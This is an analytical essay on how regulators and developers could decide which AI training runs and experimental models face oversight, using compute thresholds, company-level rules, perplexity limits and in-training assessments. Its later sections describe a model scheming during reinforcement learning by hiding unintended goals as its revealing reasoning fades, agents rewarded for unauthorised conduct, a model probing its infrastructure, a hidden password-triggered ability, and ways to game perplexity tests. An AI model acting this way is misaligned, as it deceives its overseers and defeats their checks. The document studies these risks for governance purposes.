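*Executive Order 14110*, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, required companies to tell the government about any ongoing or planned development of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including how they protected the weights and what their safety tests had found. A company planning an experiment that large would have had to report it even if it never intended to release the model. The order also required reports on computing clusters above a certain capacity.

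*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) found that the order did not specify whether fine-tuning counted towards the threshold, and that no known model had crossed 10^26 by the end of 2024. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, so the model threshold had almost no chance to work. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes a 2026 order that expands federal oversight of advanced models only on a voluntary basis.

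California's SB 1047 would have gone further. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid "critical harms", such as mass casualties or damage above $500 million. The cost condition could have exempted an unusually cheap run that passed the computation threshold, since Heim and Koessler put the price of 10^26 operations at about $70 million on optimistic assumptions.

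Under SB 1047, fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, would have created a new covered model. Less fine-tuning would have created a "derivative" of the original. But Pistillo and Villalobos conclude that fine-tuning would not have counted if the original model was below the threshold. A developer could have pretrained a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, fine-tuned it with another 5 × 10^25 and remained outside the law.

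An earlier draft of the bill also covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. This would have accounted for better training methods, but developers would have had to predict benchmark scores before training. Governor Newsom vetoed the final bill in September 2024, asking whether the state should instead "evaluate the system's actual risks regardless of these factors".

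### One company's experiments under five rules

Suppose a company trains ten experimental models from scratch in one year, one after another, using 5 × 10^25 FLOP for each. Together they use five times a 10^26 FLOP threshold, but each run uses only half that amount. If training efficiency has tripled since last year, each model is also about as capable as one that took 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP a year ago, which was above the threshold.

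The company also has an older base model, trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. One team spends 10^25 FLOP on an experimental branch of it. Another spends 2 × 10^25 FLOP distilling it into a smaller model. A third team runs one of the ten experimental models with 100 times the usual computation on each task.

The table shows which of these models would be covered, assuming the cluster and the company both exceed their own thresholds. Those thresholds would have to use other units, such as operations per second and dollars.

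| Model | Single run | Training including ancestors | Developer's yearly total | Cluster | Company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten separate runs of 5 × 10^25 | No | No | Yes, once the third run begins | Yes | Yes |
| One of these runs, equal to last year's 1.5 × 10^26 model | No | No | Only with other work that year | Yes | Yes |
| Branch of 10^25 from the 2 × 10^26 base | No | Yes | Only with other work that year | Yes | Yes |
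| Student of 2 × 10^25, distilled from the base | No | Only if a teacher counts as an ancestor | Only with other work that year | Yes | Yes |
| Experimental model with 100 times the computation at use | No | No | Only with other work, or if the total includes use | Yes, if it runs there | Yes |

A threshold on single runs is the easiest to apply in advance but also the easiest to avoid. If the threshold is 10^26 operations, a company can stop a run at 9 × 10^25, save a checkpoint and call the continuation a new run.

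Counting ancestors prevents this, but someone then has to decide what belongs in the sum. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) lists some awkward cases. If a run crashes and restarts from a checkpoint, the developer has to know whether to count the repeated work twice. It also has to know whether to include a training technique that produced no improvement. If models eventually keep learning while people use them, all of their use might count as training.

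Pistillo and Villalobos suggest ignoring fine-tuning until it exceeds 15% of the original computation. They looked for the smallest improvement that would stand out from random variation, which they took to be a 2% fall in prediction error. In the scaling law they used, error falls in proportion to computation raised to the power −0.15, so a 2% fall requires

0.98^(−1/0.15) = 1.144

times as much computation, or 14.4% more. Their rule would spare thousands of small developers who adapt public models. It is less convincing for experiments inside a large company, because a branch can become more persistent or better at evading controls with no improvement in prediction. They also acknowledge one method that greatly improved results with 0.1% to 1% of the original computation.

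A yearly total has no such problem with families of models, and the company can't avoid it by splitting a run. If the total reset each January, the company could still train one 9 × 10^25 model in December and another the next month, so the law should use a rolling 12-month period. An outsider can also check the total more easily than a model's ancestry. A cloud provider knows how much computing a customer bought, but an inspector would need the customer's records to divide it correctly among ten experiments.

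A rule for clusters would apply before anyone had decided what to train. Suppose it covered clusters with a peak speed of at least 10^20 FLOP per second, or about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 processors. A cluster at that threshold, running at a quarter of its peak speed, could finish one of the ten experimental runs in 23 days. But the company could use two clusters of half that size, finish all ten runs in less than eight months and stay below the threshold at both. The owner of a cluster may also know little about the models on it, because some owners rent capacity to other companies, as SpaceX does to Anthropic and Google, according to Epoch AI. The owner could be responsible for physical security and for reporting who rents the processors, but only the developer can monitor a training run properly.

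Clusters and companies have a "yes" in every row because rules attached to them apply regardless of the model being trained. Those rules would cover even a tiny model on a scaling ladder, so they need another criterion for choosing which experiments deserve attention.

### How much computing goes to experiments

The hypothetical company's ten runs would be a small part of a leading developer's research. Denain and Wu, who found that final training runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024, convert computation into money with the formula

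cost = C / (H × U × 3,600) × P

where H is a processor's peak speed, U is the share of it achieved and P is the processor's hourly price. For pretraining they assume that U is between 0.15 and 0.35 and that P is between $1.50 and $3. On those assumptions, an experimental run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP costs roughly $60 million to $280 million, and all ten cost $0.6 billion to $2.8 billion. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing in 2026, so the ten runs would take between 1% and 6% of that, or less with newer processors.

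The 9.6% estimate for OpenAI depends on several guesses. Epoch AI started from press reports of documents that OpenAI had shown to investors in September 2024. These included projections for the last months of the year. The reports gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the latter spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which made the research bill $2 billion and the total $5 billion. It then estimated the cost of the final run behind each model released between spring 2024 and spring 2025. For GPT-4.5, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 processors running for 90 to 165 days, and a range of prices. Multiplying the low ends gives $130 million, and multiplying the high ends gives $1.2 billion.

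The other two companies in Denain and Wu's study, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their research computing costs when they went public, so most of the uncertainty is in the cost of their final runs. Final runs made up an estimated 22.6% of MiniMax's research computing costs, but one video model accounts for about 40% of that final-run spending, and it might have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the company's video models, the share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%.

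Experiments account for at most the remaining 77% to 90% of spending, and probably for a smaller share of the operations. If everything outside OpenAI's final runs used processors half as efficiently as those runs did, the final runs would account for about 18% of the operations, compared with 9.6% of the spending. A threshold that applied only to final runs would still leave out most of the computation at all three companies, unless experiments were far less efficient than that.

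These estimates don't show how large individual experiments are, but there is a technical reason to expect some to be large. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that researchers need a lot of computing to test whether a new algorithm works at scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues found that much of the improvement in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023 appears only in larger runs. A company that tests only at small scale could therefore reject an algorithm that would work well in a larger run.

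At this level of spending, a yearly limit of 10^26 FLOP would be very low. On Denain and Wu's assumptions, that much computation costs $120 million to $560 million, and OpenAI's 2024 research budget would have covered it in about 9 to 41 days. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. A yearly total would quickly identify every leading developer, but it would be almost no help in deciding which of their runs to examine.

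### How quickly a fixed threshold goes out of date

Researchers usually measure progress in training efficiency by how much less computation a model needs each year to reach the same ability. In 2024, Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated that the computation needed for pretraining halved every 8 months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. That is an efficiency gain of about 2.8 times a year, close to the tripling in the hypothetical.

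Epoch AI's more recent estimate is much higher. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, Anson Ho put the gain at around 10 times a year once post-training is included, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates 16 to 60 times a year, depending on how it combines the data.

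| Estimate | Yearly gain | Computation needed last year to match a 5 × 10^25 run today |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024, pretraining only | 2.8 times | 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Epoch AI, 2026, low end | 2 times | 1 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Epoch AI, 2026, central | 10 times | 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Epoch AI, 2026, high end | 50 times | 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP |
| MIRI, highest figure | 60 times | 3 × 10^27 FLOP |

The range is wide because developers seldom publish how much computation they used, and few benchmarks stay useful for long. Ho also warns that some of the statistical methods, including one of his own, assume that every laboratory has equally good algorithms and data at any given time. Dropping this assumption could lower the estimated growth rate by up to a factor of nine. He thinks much of the gain comes from better training data, including data generated by other models, and some comes from using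 more computation with methods that work best at scale.

Even at the low end, each of the ten experimental models would match one that was at the threshold a year earlier. So a fixed threshold misses increasingly capable models as methods improve. It also covers more models every year because computing gets cheaper and companies spend more on it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that 81 models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 165 would exceed 10^25. Lowering the threshold would catch the efficient experiments but bring in still more companies, many of them far behind the frontier.

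Models trained with more computation are not always more capable, either. According to Epoch AI's September 2025 newsletter, OpenAI used less training computation for GPT-5 than for its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because the company put more post-training into a smaller model.

One way to adjust for efficiency is to tie the threshold to each developer's flagship model. If the flagship took F operations to train and efficiency has since improved by a factor g, an experimental run could match it with about F/g operations. For a flagship trained a year ago with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, Ho's central estimate gives a threshold of 2 × 10^25, which would cover all ten experiments. But his 80% range puts the threshold anywhere from 4 × 10^24 to 10^26, and at the upper end it would cover none of them. A developer that fits its own scaling curves, as Reflection does, would know g much better than the government,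 so the law could require it to disclose its measurement.

### Distillation and heavy use

Distillation makes the sum harder to calculate because a student model also benefits from the computation used to train its teacher. Pistillo and Villalobos cite experiments in which the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less computation. Ho cites an early case, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the teacher's training computation.

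Pistillo and Villalobos recommend assuming that learning from a teacher can reduce the computation a model needs by up to about a factor of ten. The hypothetical student would then count as 2 × 10^26 FLOP instead of 2 × 10^25 and would be covered. Another approach is to add the teacher's computation to the student's, making 2.2 × 10^26. This works when the same company trained both, but a company that learns from a competitor's model can't know how much computation went into the teacher. Anthropic says that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude in this way. Since web pages now contain much AI-written text, nearly every new model also has some unacknowledged teachers. For experiments inside one company, adding the teacher's computation seems the better rule, because the company has both numbers and no one has to agree on a multiplier.

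Computation at the time of use is a different problem, because the weights do not change at all. A model can often do better if it reasons for longer or makes many attempts and keeps the best. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, suggests a rough conversion in which each tenfold increase in computation at use is worth 0.7 of a tenfold increase in pretraining. A hundredfold increase is then worth

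10^(0.7 × 2) = 25

times as much pretraining, so the hypothetical model of 5 × 10^25 FLOP would perform roughly like one of 1.3 × 10^27. The conversion is only a rule of thumb. Extra computation helps most with long tasks and with problems whose answers are easy to check, such as mathematics and programming, and many methods reach a point where more of it does nothing.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the EU's AI Act, the 2023 executive order and Britain's emerging rules, and finds that none attaches a duty to the computation used to run a model. Ord considers adding a second, lower threshold, perhaps 10^24 FLOP, for models with post-training that lets them benefit from heavy use, but finds this more complicated and less clear than a single threshold. A threshold that included computation at use would be harder still to apply, because the same model would be covered or not depending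 on how it was used. Including use in a yearly total would also be flawed, because at a company with millions of customers the total would largely measure sales.

Ord points out that a thief who steals a model that needs enormous computation for each task still has to pay for that computation. The weights of an experimental model like this are therefore worth less to a criminal group, though probably not to a government with its own data centres. The more immediate danger is inside the company, which already has the processors.

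### Computation or capability tests

All these corrections are meant to make compute a better guide to what a model can do. Testing the model directly might seem simpler, as Newsom's veto message implies. A capability test would identify the efficient experiment, the distilled student and the dangerous branch without any dispute over which earlier models they came from. If testers gave the model enough compute, the test would also show how heavy use affects what it can do.

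But nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet, so a capability trigger can't require a developer to secure its systems before training starts. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a model's abilities are especially hard to establish while training is still changing them. They also see a perverse incentive, because if discovering a dangerous ability brings a developer under the law, the developer has a reason not to look for one. A compute threshold avoids this problem because a developer already knows how much computation it has bought.

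*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes the choice of any threshold as a compromise between what ought to attract scrutiny and what regulators can measure. Heim and Koessler propose a sensible version of that compromise, in which compute determines which models the developer must test and the test results determine the safeguards. The developer can't avoid scrutiny by not testing, but it still has an incentive to test badly, so someone outside the company would have to check some of the tests.

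The two-stage approach also makes the exact threshold less important. A low threshold that covers many harmless experiments is tolerable if crossing it requires only a short automated test and secure storage, but it would make research much slower if crossing it required weeks of outside evaluation.

### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating developers rather than models. Their law would apply to any developer spending more than a certain amount on AI research, for example $1 billion in the previous year or planned for the current one. Financial regulators often oversee whole banks in this way, because a bank's products change quickly and their safety depends on how the whole bank operates. A company could no longer avoid the law by splitting a training run, because the law would apply regardless of where one model ended and the next began.

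Under one version of their proposal, a covered developer would report regularly on whether it had found major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in any system it was "training, storing, or deploying". That wording includes all of the hypothetical company's models, even a checkpoint that nobody is using. It would also have included OpenAI's research model, whatever its size. The law could also cover things other than models, such as staff vetting and the protection of research secrets. This broader coverage is useful for experiments because a training method that triples efficiency may be worth more to a thief than the weights of the small model used to prove it works.

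An obvious way to evade the rule is to divide spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and that with so few frontier developers, such a scheme would be easy to spot.

Smaller companies are a harder problem. MiniMax spent $141 million on research computing in the period Denain and Wu studied, and Z.ai spent $216 million, so both would probably have fallen well below a $1 billion trigger. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, companies of that size could soon train models as capable as today's flagships. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer for dangerous models behind the frontier. They argue that the leading companies would still need separate rules, because new kinds of risk will probably appear there first. A legislature could keep a model threshold for everyone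 else, so a small company with one very large run would still have to report it.

A rule for the company also leaves open which experiments its staff must examine. A developer that has to look for dangerous capabilities in "any" of its systems can't test thousands of small runs thoroughly, so without guidance from the law, it will choose for itself which ones to focus on. Counting computation is still useful here. The law could require a covered company to record all its runs and to test any model whose training computation, including that of its ancestors and any teacher the company owns, exceeds a set fraction of the flagship's. In the hypothetical, a threshold of one tenth of the 2 × 10^26 base would be 2 × 10^25. The ten experiments, the branch, and the student (with its teacher's computation included) would be above that, and a 300-million-parameter model on a scaling ladder would be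 far below it.

Lawfare reports that the US executive branch is considering a self-regulatory organisation for AI, which could administer company-level rules. This industry body would answer to a government supervisor, and its rules would bind every frontier developer. It could revise a technical fraction like this one much faster than a legislature could amend a statute. Critics expect the industry to capture it, and its members would have an obvious reason to vote against a low fraction.

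## OpenAI's proposal to limit training by perplexity

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limiting training by how well a pretrained model predicts text, rather than by how much compute a developer puts into it. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most AI methods only harness the intelligence that comes from training a very good predictor on a very large body of data. If so, oversight should track the quality of the predictor.

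### Log-perplexity in three tokens

A language model assigns a probability to every token that might come next in a text. To calculate log-perplexity, as Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, one takes the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, takes the negative natural logarithm of each, and averages the results:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

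Researchers also call this cross-entropy loss or pretraining loss. Suppose a line of code continues with three tokens:

| Token that came next | Probability the model gave it | Negative logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| Second | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| Third | 0.8 | 0.22 |
| Average | | 0.77 |

A perfect predictor would score 0. One bad prediction can greatly increase the average. If the model had given the third token a probability of only 0.01, the average would have been 2.23. If it had given that token a probability of 0, the average would have been infinite, regardless of its predictions for the other two.

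### OpenAI's curve

Pachocki published OpenAI's scores for 13 models, measured on a fixed sample of the company's own code that it kept out of training. Aubard (2026) reports the main figures in *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes*. The last column converts each score into a typical probability for the correct token, e^(−score).

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
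| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| An unnamed model with new results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

These differences compound with every token. Over a typical 100-token passage, the model at 0.76 assigns the correct sequence about 10 billion times the probability that GPT-3.5 does.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated for METR that the scores fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the data give a speedup of four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). OpenAI would get from 0.76 to Pachocki's range in five or six months at the faster rate and in roughly three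 years at the slower one.

Extrapolating from the faster rate is risky. In *gw's Shortform* on LessWrong, gw (2026) points out that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and that the company's Greg Brockman described the model of about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The drop in perplexity could therefore come from accumulated research being applied all at once, followed by a few larger runs. gw treats this as the default explanation but does not claim to know that it is right. It fits the curve, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, describes as almost flat from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, nearly three years later. Mowshowitz also reports the researcher Toby Ord's worry that the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, though OpenAI admits that its sample of code is small.

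Pachocki calls the 0.68–0.70 range an extrapolation and says he doesn't know what the new capabilities will be. He also expects models to recognise tests more often by then, and the main methods of checking their alignment to work less well. He therefore wants developers to agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and to commit not to cross them until people's ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a concrete milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. After reaching the milestone, developers would move to the next limit.

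### Which models the limit would cover

A developer can measure the log-perplexity of a flagship, an experimental model or a half-trained checkpoint by running the same sample of text through each, whether or not it plans to sell the model. It doesn't need to write tasks or grade answers. OpenAI's chart includes an internal model.

Suppose the common limit is 0.70 and a company's flagship is at 0.74. A researcher wants to try a new training method at full scale, and predicts from small trial runs that the final score will be 0.69. The company could not finish that run, even if it planned to delete the weights the next day, but it could stop at 0.71 and study the model it had. The small models on a scaling ladder would be far enough above the limit to need no exemption. Under a compute threshold, a company could escape the limit by using a more efficient method, and someone would have to decide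 how much of a teacher model's computation to count. A limit on the score avoids both problems.

Pachocki wants shared norms for evaluating such models, and for challenging the safety arguments behind them, "by the time they are first used". First use can come long before release. Read strictly, the phrase could mean when a researcher first tries a checkpoint, though a company might prefer to count from wider internal deployment.

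The passage David Manheim (2026) quotes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* does not specify when developers would measure their models against the limits. A developer that measured only at the end of a run could find that it had already broken its promise, so it would need to forecast the score before starting and then check it during training. The rule would also have to define where pretraining ends. Beam had a stage between pretraining and post-training, and a company could stop "pretraining" at 0.71 and keep training the model on text under another name. Measuring every checkpoint up to the start of reinforcement learning would prevent that.

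A much larger gap is that the limit applies only to pretraining and not to reinforcement learning. A company could run unlimited reinforcement learning experiments on a pretrained model just short of the limit. OpenAI's research model learned to probe the infrastructure around it during reinforcement learning, which the limit would not have covered.

### Different tokens, different scores

Log-perplexity is an average per token, and companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two companies' models predict the same text equally well, each with a total loss of 700. The first company divides the text into 1,000 tokens, so its model scores 0.70, while the second divides it into 1,300, so its model scores 0.54. Under a limit of 0.68, only the second company would have to stop.

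Manheim raised this objection on the day of the post because Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI does, so a careless comparison would make Anthropic's models look much closer to any limit. Three OpenAI employees quickly replied that the post was not a specific proposal and that adjusting for tokens was not hard. They are right about the adjustment. If the text is 4,000 bytes long, both models have a loss of 0.175 per byte. But the two companies must also use the same text, since some text is easier to predict than other text. Manheim's remaining complaint was that a good-faith proposal for a common rule shouldn't leave competitors to explain why it needs changing to be fair.

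The same problem may affect OpenAI's own curve. Mowshowitz notes a concern that the company changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and may not have corrected for this. If the newer tokenizer produces fewer tokens from the same text, the later models would look worse than they are, and part of the curve's flat stretch would be misleading.

In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think a third party could easily make a shared dataset for all the leading companies. Each company has so far used its own, so when Anthropic published its curve on 4 December, four days after Mowshowitz had called on it to do so, its scores were not directly comparable with OpenAI's.

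### Making a model look worse

Developers usually want high test scores, but under this limit a developer would want its model to predict the official text badly and work well everywhere else.

Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its log-perplexity would be infinite on any text containing a Z, because it gives that letter zero probability. A milder trick would be to have the model assign a tenth of its probability to nonsense tokens. Every real token's probability would fall to 90% of what it was, which adds −ln 0.9, or about 0.105, to the log-perplexity. A model at 0.68 would score about 0.79, and its developer could ignore the nonsense tokens when using it.

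An auditor would catch both tricks. Larsen and colleagues worry more about subtler ones, and about honest changes that have the same effect, such as training a model to predict several tokens at once. They suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out any ability the company has hidden. In a reply to Manheim, Zach Stein-Perlman argued that it is surely easy to raise perplexity while barely hurting useful capabilities. Manheim thought most other plausible measures would be easier to game. That is probably true of written safety arguments, but less obviously true of a broad set of capability tests.

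### Gains after pretraining

The most damaging evidence against a limit on perplexity alone comes from Anthropic. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, praises log-perplexity as a research tool but points out that it does not depend on reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces his comparison of OpenAI models, with scores on AECI, Anthropic's capability index:

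| Model | Log-perplexity | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 predict text almost equally well, but o3 is 22 points more capable. That difference is about a year and a half of progress at Anthropic's pace up to October 2025. A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, even though o3 is more capable.

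Kaplan also fears that a limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. OpenAI's experience in July supports the concern, because some of its agents earned rewards for unauthorised behaviour.

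How much a limit would slow progress is an empirical question, and Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, has made a first attempt to answer it. Ivanov took 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and measured their log-perplexity in a way that doesn't depend on tokens. He then fitted

capability = a + b × log-perplexity + c × release date

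where capability is the score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The coefficient c shows how much models improve each year when their log-perplexity stays the same. It came to 6.9 points, against 13.3 points a year for the best models of this kind, or 52% of the pace, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. On that estimate, a limit could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. The result hardly changed when Ivanov measured log-perplexity on web pages instead of code.

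Ivanov is unsure whether this applies to the leading closed models. The developers in his sample were also free to improve pretraining. Under a limit, developers would put more money and people into other improvements, so the slowdown might well be smaller. Larsen and colleagues think today's pretrained models may already be good enough for post-training to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build stronger systems without breaking the limit.

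Perplexity can also fall without a matching jump in measured abilities. Techkoll reports that neither Epoch's index nor METR's own shows a break matching the sudden fall in OpenAI's log-perplexity. Three METR researchers suggest that models differ not only in how well they predict text but also in how well they use many tokens of output, for example to reason through a problem, and that the balance between these skills has varied across OpenAI's models. This is only a hypothesis, but it makes it harder to trust a forecast that "transformative" abilities will appear at a particular perplexity score.

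In response, Kaplan proposes tracking log-perplexity together with overall capability after training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He thinks these measures could be combined with Amodei's proposed waiting period. Pachocki had also mentioned "other measurements", so the two companies disagree less than the headlines suggested.

### Unused progress and the missing judge

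A limit on finished models would not stop companies from finding better training methods in small experiments and saving them for later. If training efficiency tripled during a year under the limit, the first run afterwards would have the effect of three times as much computation on the same processors. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic shares this worry. A thief or a company that broke the agreement could use the saved methods before the limit ended.

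Larsen and colleagues reply that almost any way of slowing AI leaves some progress to happen faster later. They think the delay is worthwhile unless that faster progress does more harm than the extra time did good, and they say developers might lift the limit gradually or never. They would favour the proposal much more if it also restricted research on better pretraining methods. The rules would then cover the small experiments, even though the models these produce are harmless in themselves.

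Overall, they think a perplexity limit "would be good, but less good than other pacing proposals". They would add further limits because it doesn't cover post-training, and they expect that people would notice the worst cheating and tighten the standard. Stein-Perlman is more hostile to the proposal and would rather cap the computation companies use or delay deployment.

Larsen and colleagues support the proposal only if a reasonable third party judges compliance, and Pachocki's post doesn't name one. Mowshowitz writes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, connected the idea to the White House Accords, in which AI companies agreed to establish safety standards. But Aubard found no signed agreement on perplexity and no threshold that the industry had adopted.

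Somebody would have to judge whether a new monitoring method worked well enough for training to continue, which is harder than reading a score. Stein-Perlman doubts that anyone knows how to get strong evidence of that. If each company decided for itself, the one most eager to resume could declare the milestone reached first, and its competitors would have little reason to keep waiting.

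## Proposals for checking models during training

A model could stay within a perplexity limit and still learn to deceive its developer. Four other proposals would let outsiders examine models, or at least learn about them, before release.

| Proposal | Trigger | Who sees the results | Covers an experimental model that nobody uses for work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-run assessments | Post-training of a model heading for release | Outside evaluators | Not as defined, though the methods would work |
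| Quarterly reports | The calendar | The public | No |
| Disclosures about internal deployment | Every 90 days, or sooner if use changes significantly | The public, with details for regulators and trusted evaluators | No |
| Amodei's principles for legislation | The start of training or internal deployment | Regulators, licensed testers and embedded evaluators | Yes, if it counts as a new frontier model |

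### Training-run assessments

In *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments*, Meinke (2026) proposed that outsiders examine the post-training of frontier models. The proposal came six days before OpenAI's agents began compromising Hugging Face. Meinke's employer, Apollo Research, intends to carry out such assessments, so it has a stake in the idea.

The proposal targets scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developer didn't intend. Tests of a finished model will miss a schemer only if it is good at choosing when to misbehave and nobody understands its reasoning well enough to predict its behavior in other situations.

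Such a fault may be easier to see partway through reinforcement learning than at the end. Suppose a model has acquired an unintended goal, and acting on it earns less reward in some tasks. The model may then earn more reward by behaving well during training while keeping the goal, and training will reinforce the pretence. At first, the model probably has to work out this strategy in its written reasoning, where people can read it. With practice it needs fewer words, and developers often penalise length, so the passages that reveal the strategy may disappear. Open misbehaviour also declines, because training penalises whatever the developer notices and makes the model more cautious.

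Developers can unintentionally make this worse if they respond to alarming reasoning by training the model on examples of more acceptable reasoning. After enough rounds, that becomes hard to distinguish from training the model to hide the problem.

Meinke is unsure about all this. Meinke puts the chance somewhere above 50% that scheming, if it arises, would be visible during post-training and much harder to detect at the end, and is less confident that the written reasoning would fade than that the behaviour would change. Nobody has yet seen a schemer emerge in ordinary training, but there is some evidence for parts of the account. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites joint work with OpenAI in which models increasingly favoured a grader's preferences over users' instructions as reinforcement learning went on. In one set of Apollo's tests, GPT-5.6 also mentioned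 less often than GPT-5.5 that it was being tested. Meinke suggests that GPT-5.6 recognised these tests too easily to need to write it down, but it may instead have recognised fewer of them.

An assessment could go to three depths:

| Depth | What evaluators see | Main risk to trade secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint tests | Answers and written reasoning from intermediate checkpoints | A competitor could train its own model on a large quantity of the reasoning |
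| Data inspection | Training examples, reward systems and records of the model's attempts at tasks | Evaluators learn methods that they could pass on in a few sentences |
| Process review | A log of each branch, added dataset or repaired task, and what prompted it | Smaller, because the company can redact the log |

Data inspection can show whether training rewarded the behaviour seen in checkpoint tests. An inspector might have noticed sooner that some of OpenAI's agents were earning rewards for unauthorised conduct. Inspectors might also find that somebody had trained a model to secretly serve one person's interests, or to hide an ability until it received a password. Either would be hard to detect in the finished model unless a tester guessed the trigger.

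Keeping the analysis on the developer's machines and limiting how much data can leave would protect large amounts of data, but not a secret short enough to remember. Protecting those secrets would depend on confidentiality agreements. Meinke therefore suggests starting with an old training run, or with only the data between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave very differently. Evaluators could also send the developer instructions for an automated grader and receive only the scores.

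The assessments would run alongside training, so they need not delay a launch, but frequent tests would use computing and staff time. The gap between tests must be no longer than the time a fault stays visible, or evaluators might not test any checkpoint that shows it. In a four-week run like the one for Beam's agentic expert, weekly tests could miss a fault that was visible for only four days.

Testing checkpoints early may also be safer, because a model could show a bad habit before it is capable enough to do much damage during the test.

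Meinke defines the assessment as covering post-training "leading up to a frontier model release", so it excludes OpenAI's research model. The gap is odd because Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) uses the Hugging Face incident to argue that testing final checkpoints is not enough. The definition would be easy to broaden, because none of the methods requires a release.

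### Quarterly reports on internal models

A company could instead report every quarter, whether or not it had released anything. The main argument for this is that staff who can't release a model until they finish a safety document are likely to rush the document. A report due at release also comes after the model could already have been stolen or misused inside the company.

Moving the deadline forward to internal deployment would bring it closer to the danger but could make the rush worse. Internal systems rarely have a clear launch date, and companies would resist publishing details of models they had not announced.

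Quarterly reports would cover public models, plus any internal model that was noticeably more capable and had been in use longer than a set period. To reduce the burden, the rule could exempt models below an absolute capability threshold and let companies delay publication by a few months.

Which models must be reported depends heavily on the size of the lead that triggers a report. One possible standard is a lead of more than a year at the 2025 rate of progress, or about 15 points on Anthropic's capability index. Anthropic's internal models led its public ones by an average of about 5 points in 2026, so this standard would probably have required no reports on them. A threshold of 3 points would have covered Model 4, but the scores are uncertain enough that many cases would be disputable.

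The reports could also come too late. If the rule covers models in use for at least 30 days and staff start using one on 5 March, the model would miss the 31 March report and first appear in the 30 June report, 117 days after its first use. Anthropic's internal lead averaged about two months, so by then customers would probably have the model or something as good. The reports would be most useful for a capable model that the company never releases, because it would have no launch document.

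Fixed deadlines can also lead to rushed work, as Anthropic found with its three-month testing schedule. Reports that summarise existing evidence should be less prone to this than reports that require new tests.

The reports would not cover an experimental model that nobody uses for work, however advanced it was. An audit of the company's procedures might cover it. The auditor would check whether the company had sensible rules for when to test and disclose, including for experiments, and whether staff followed them.

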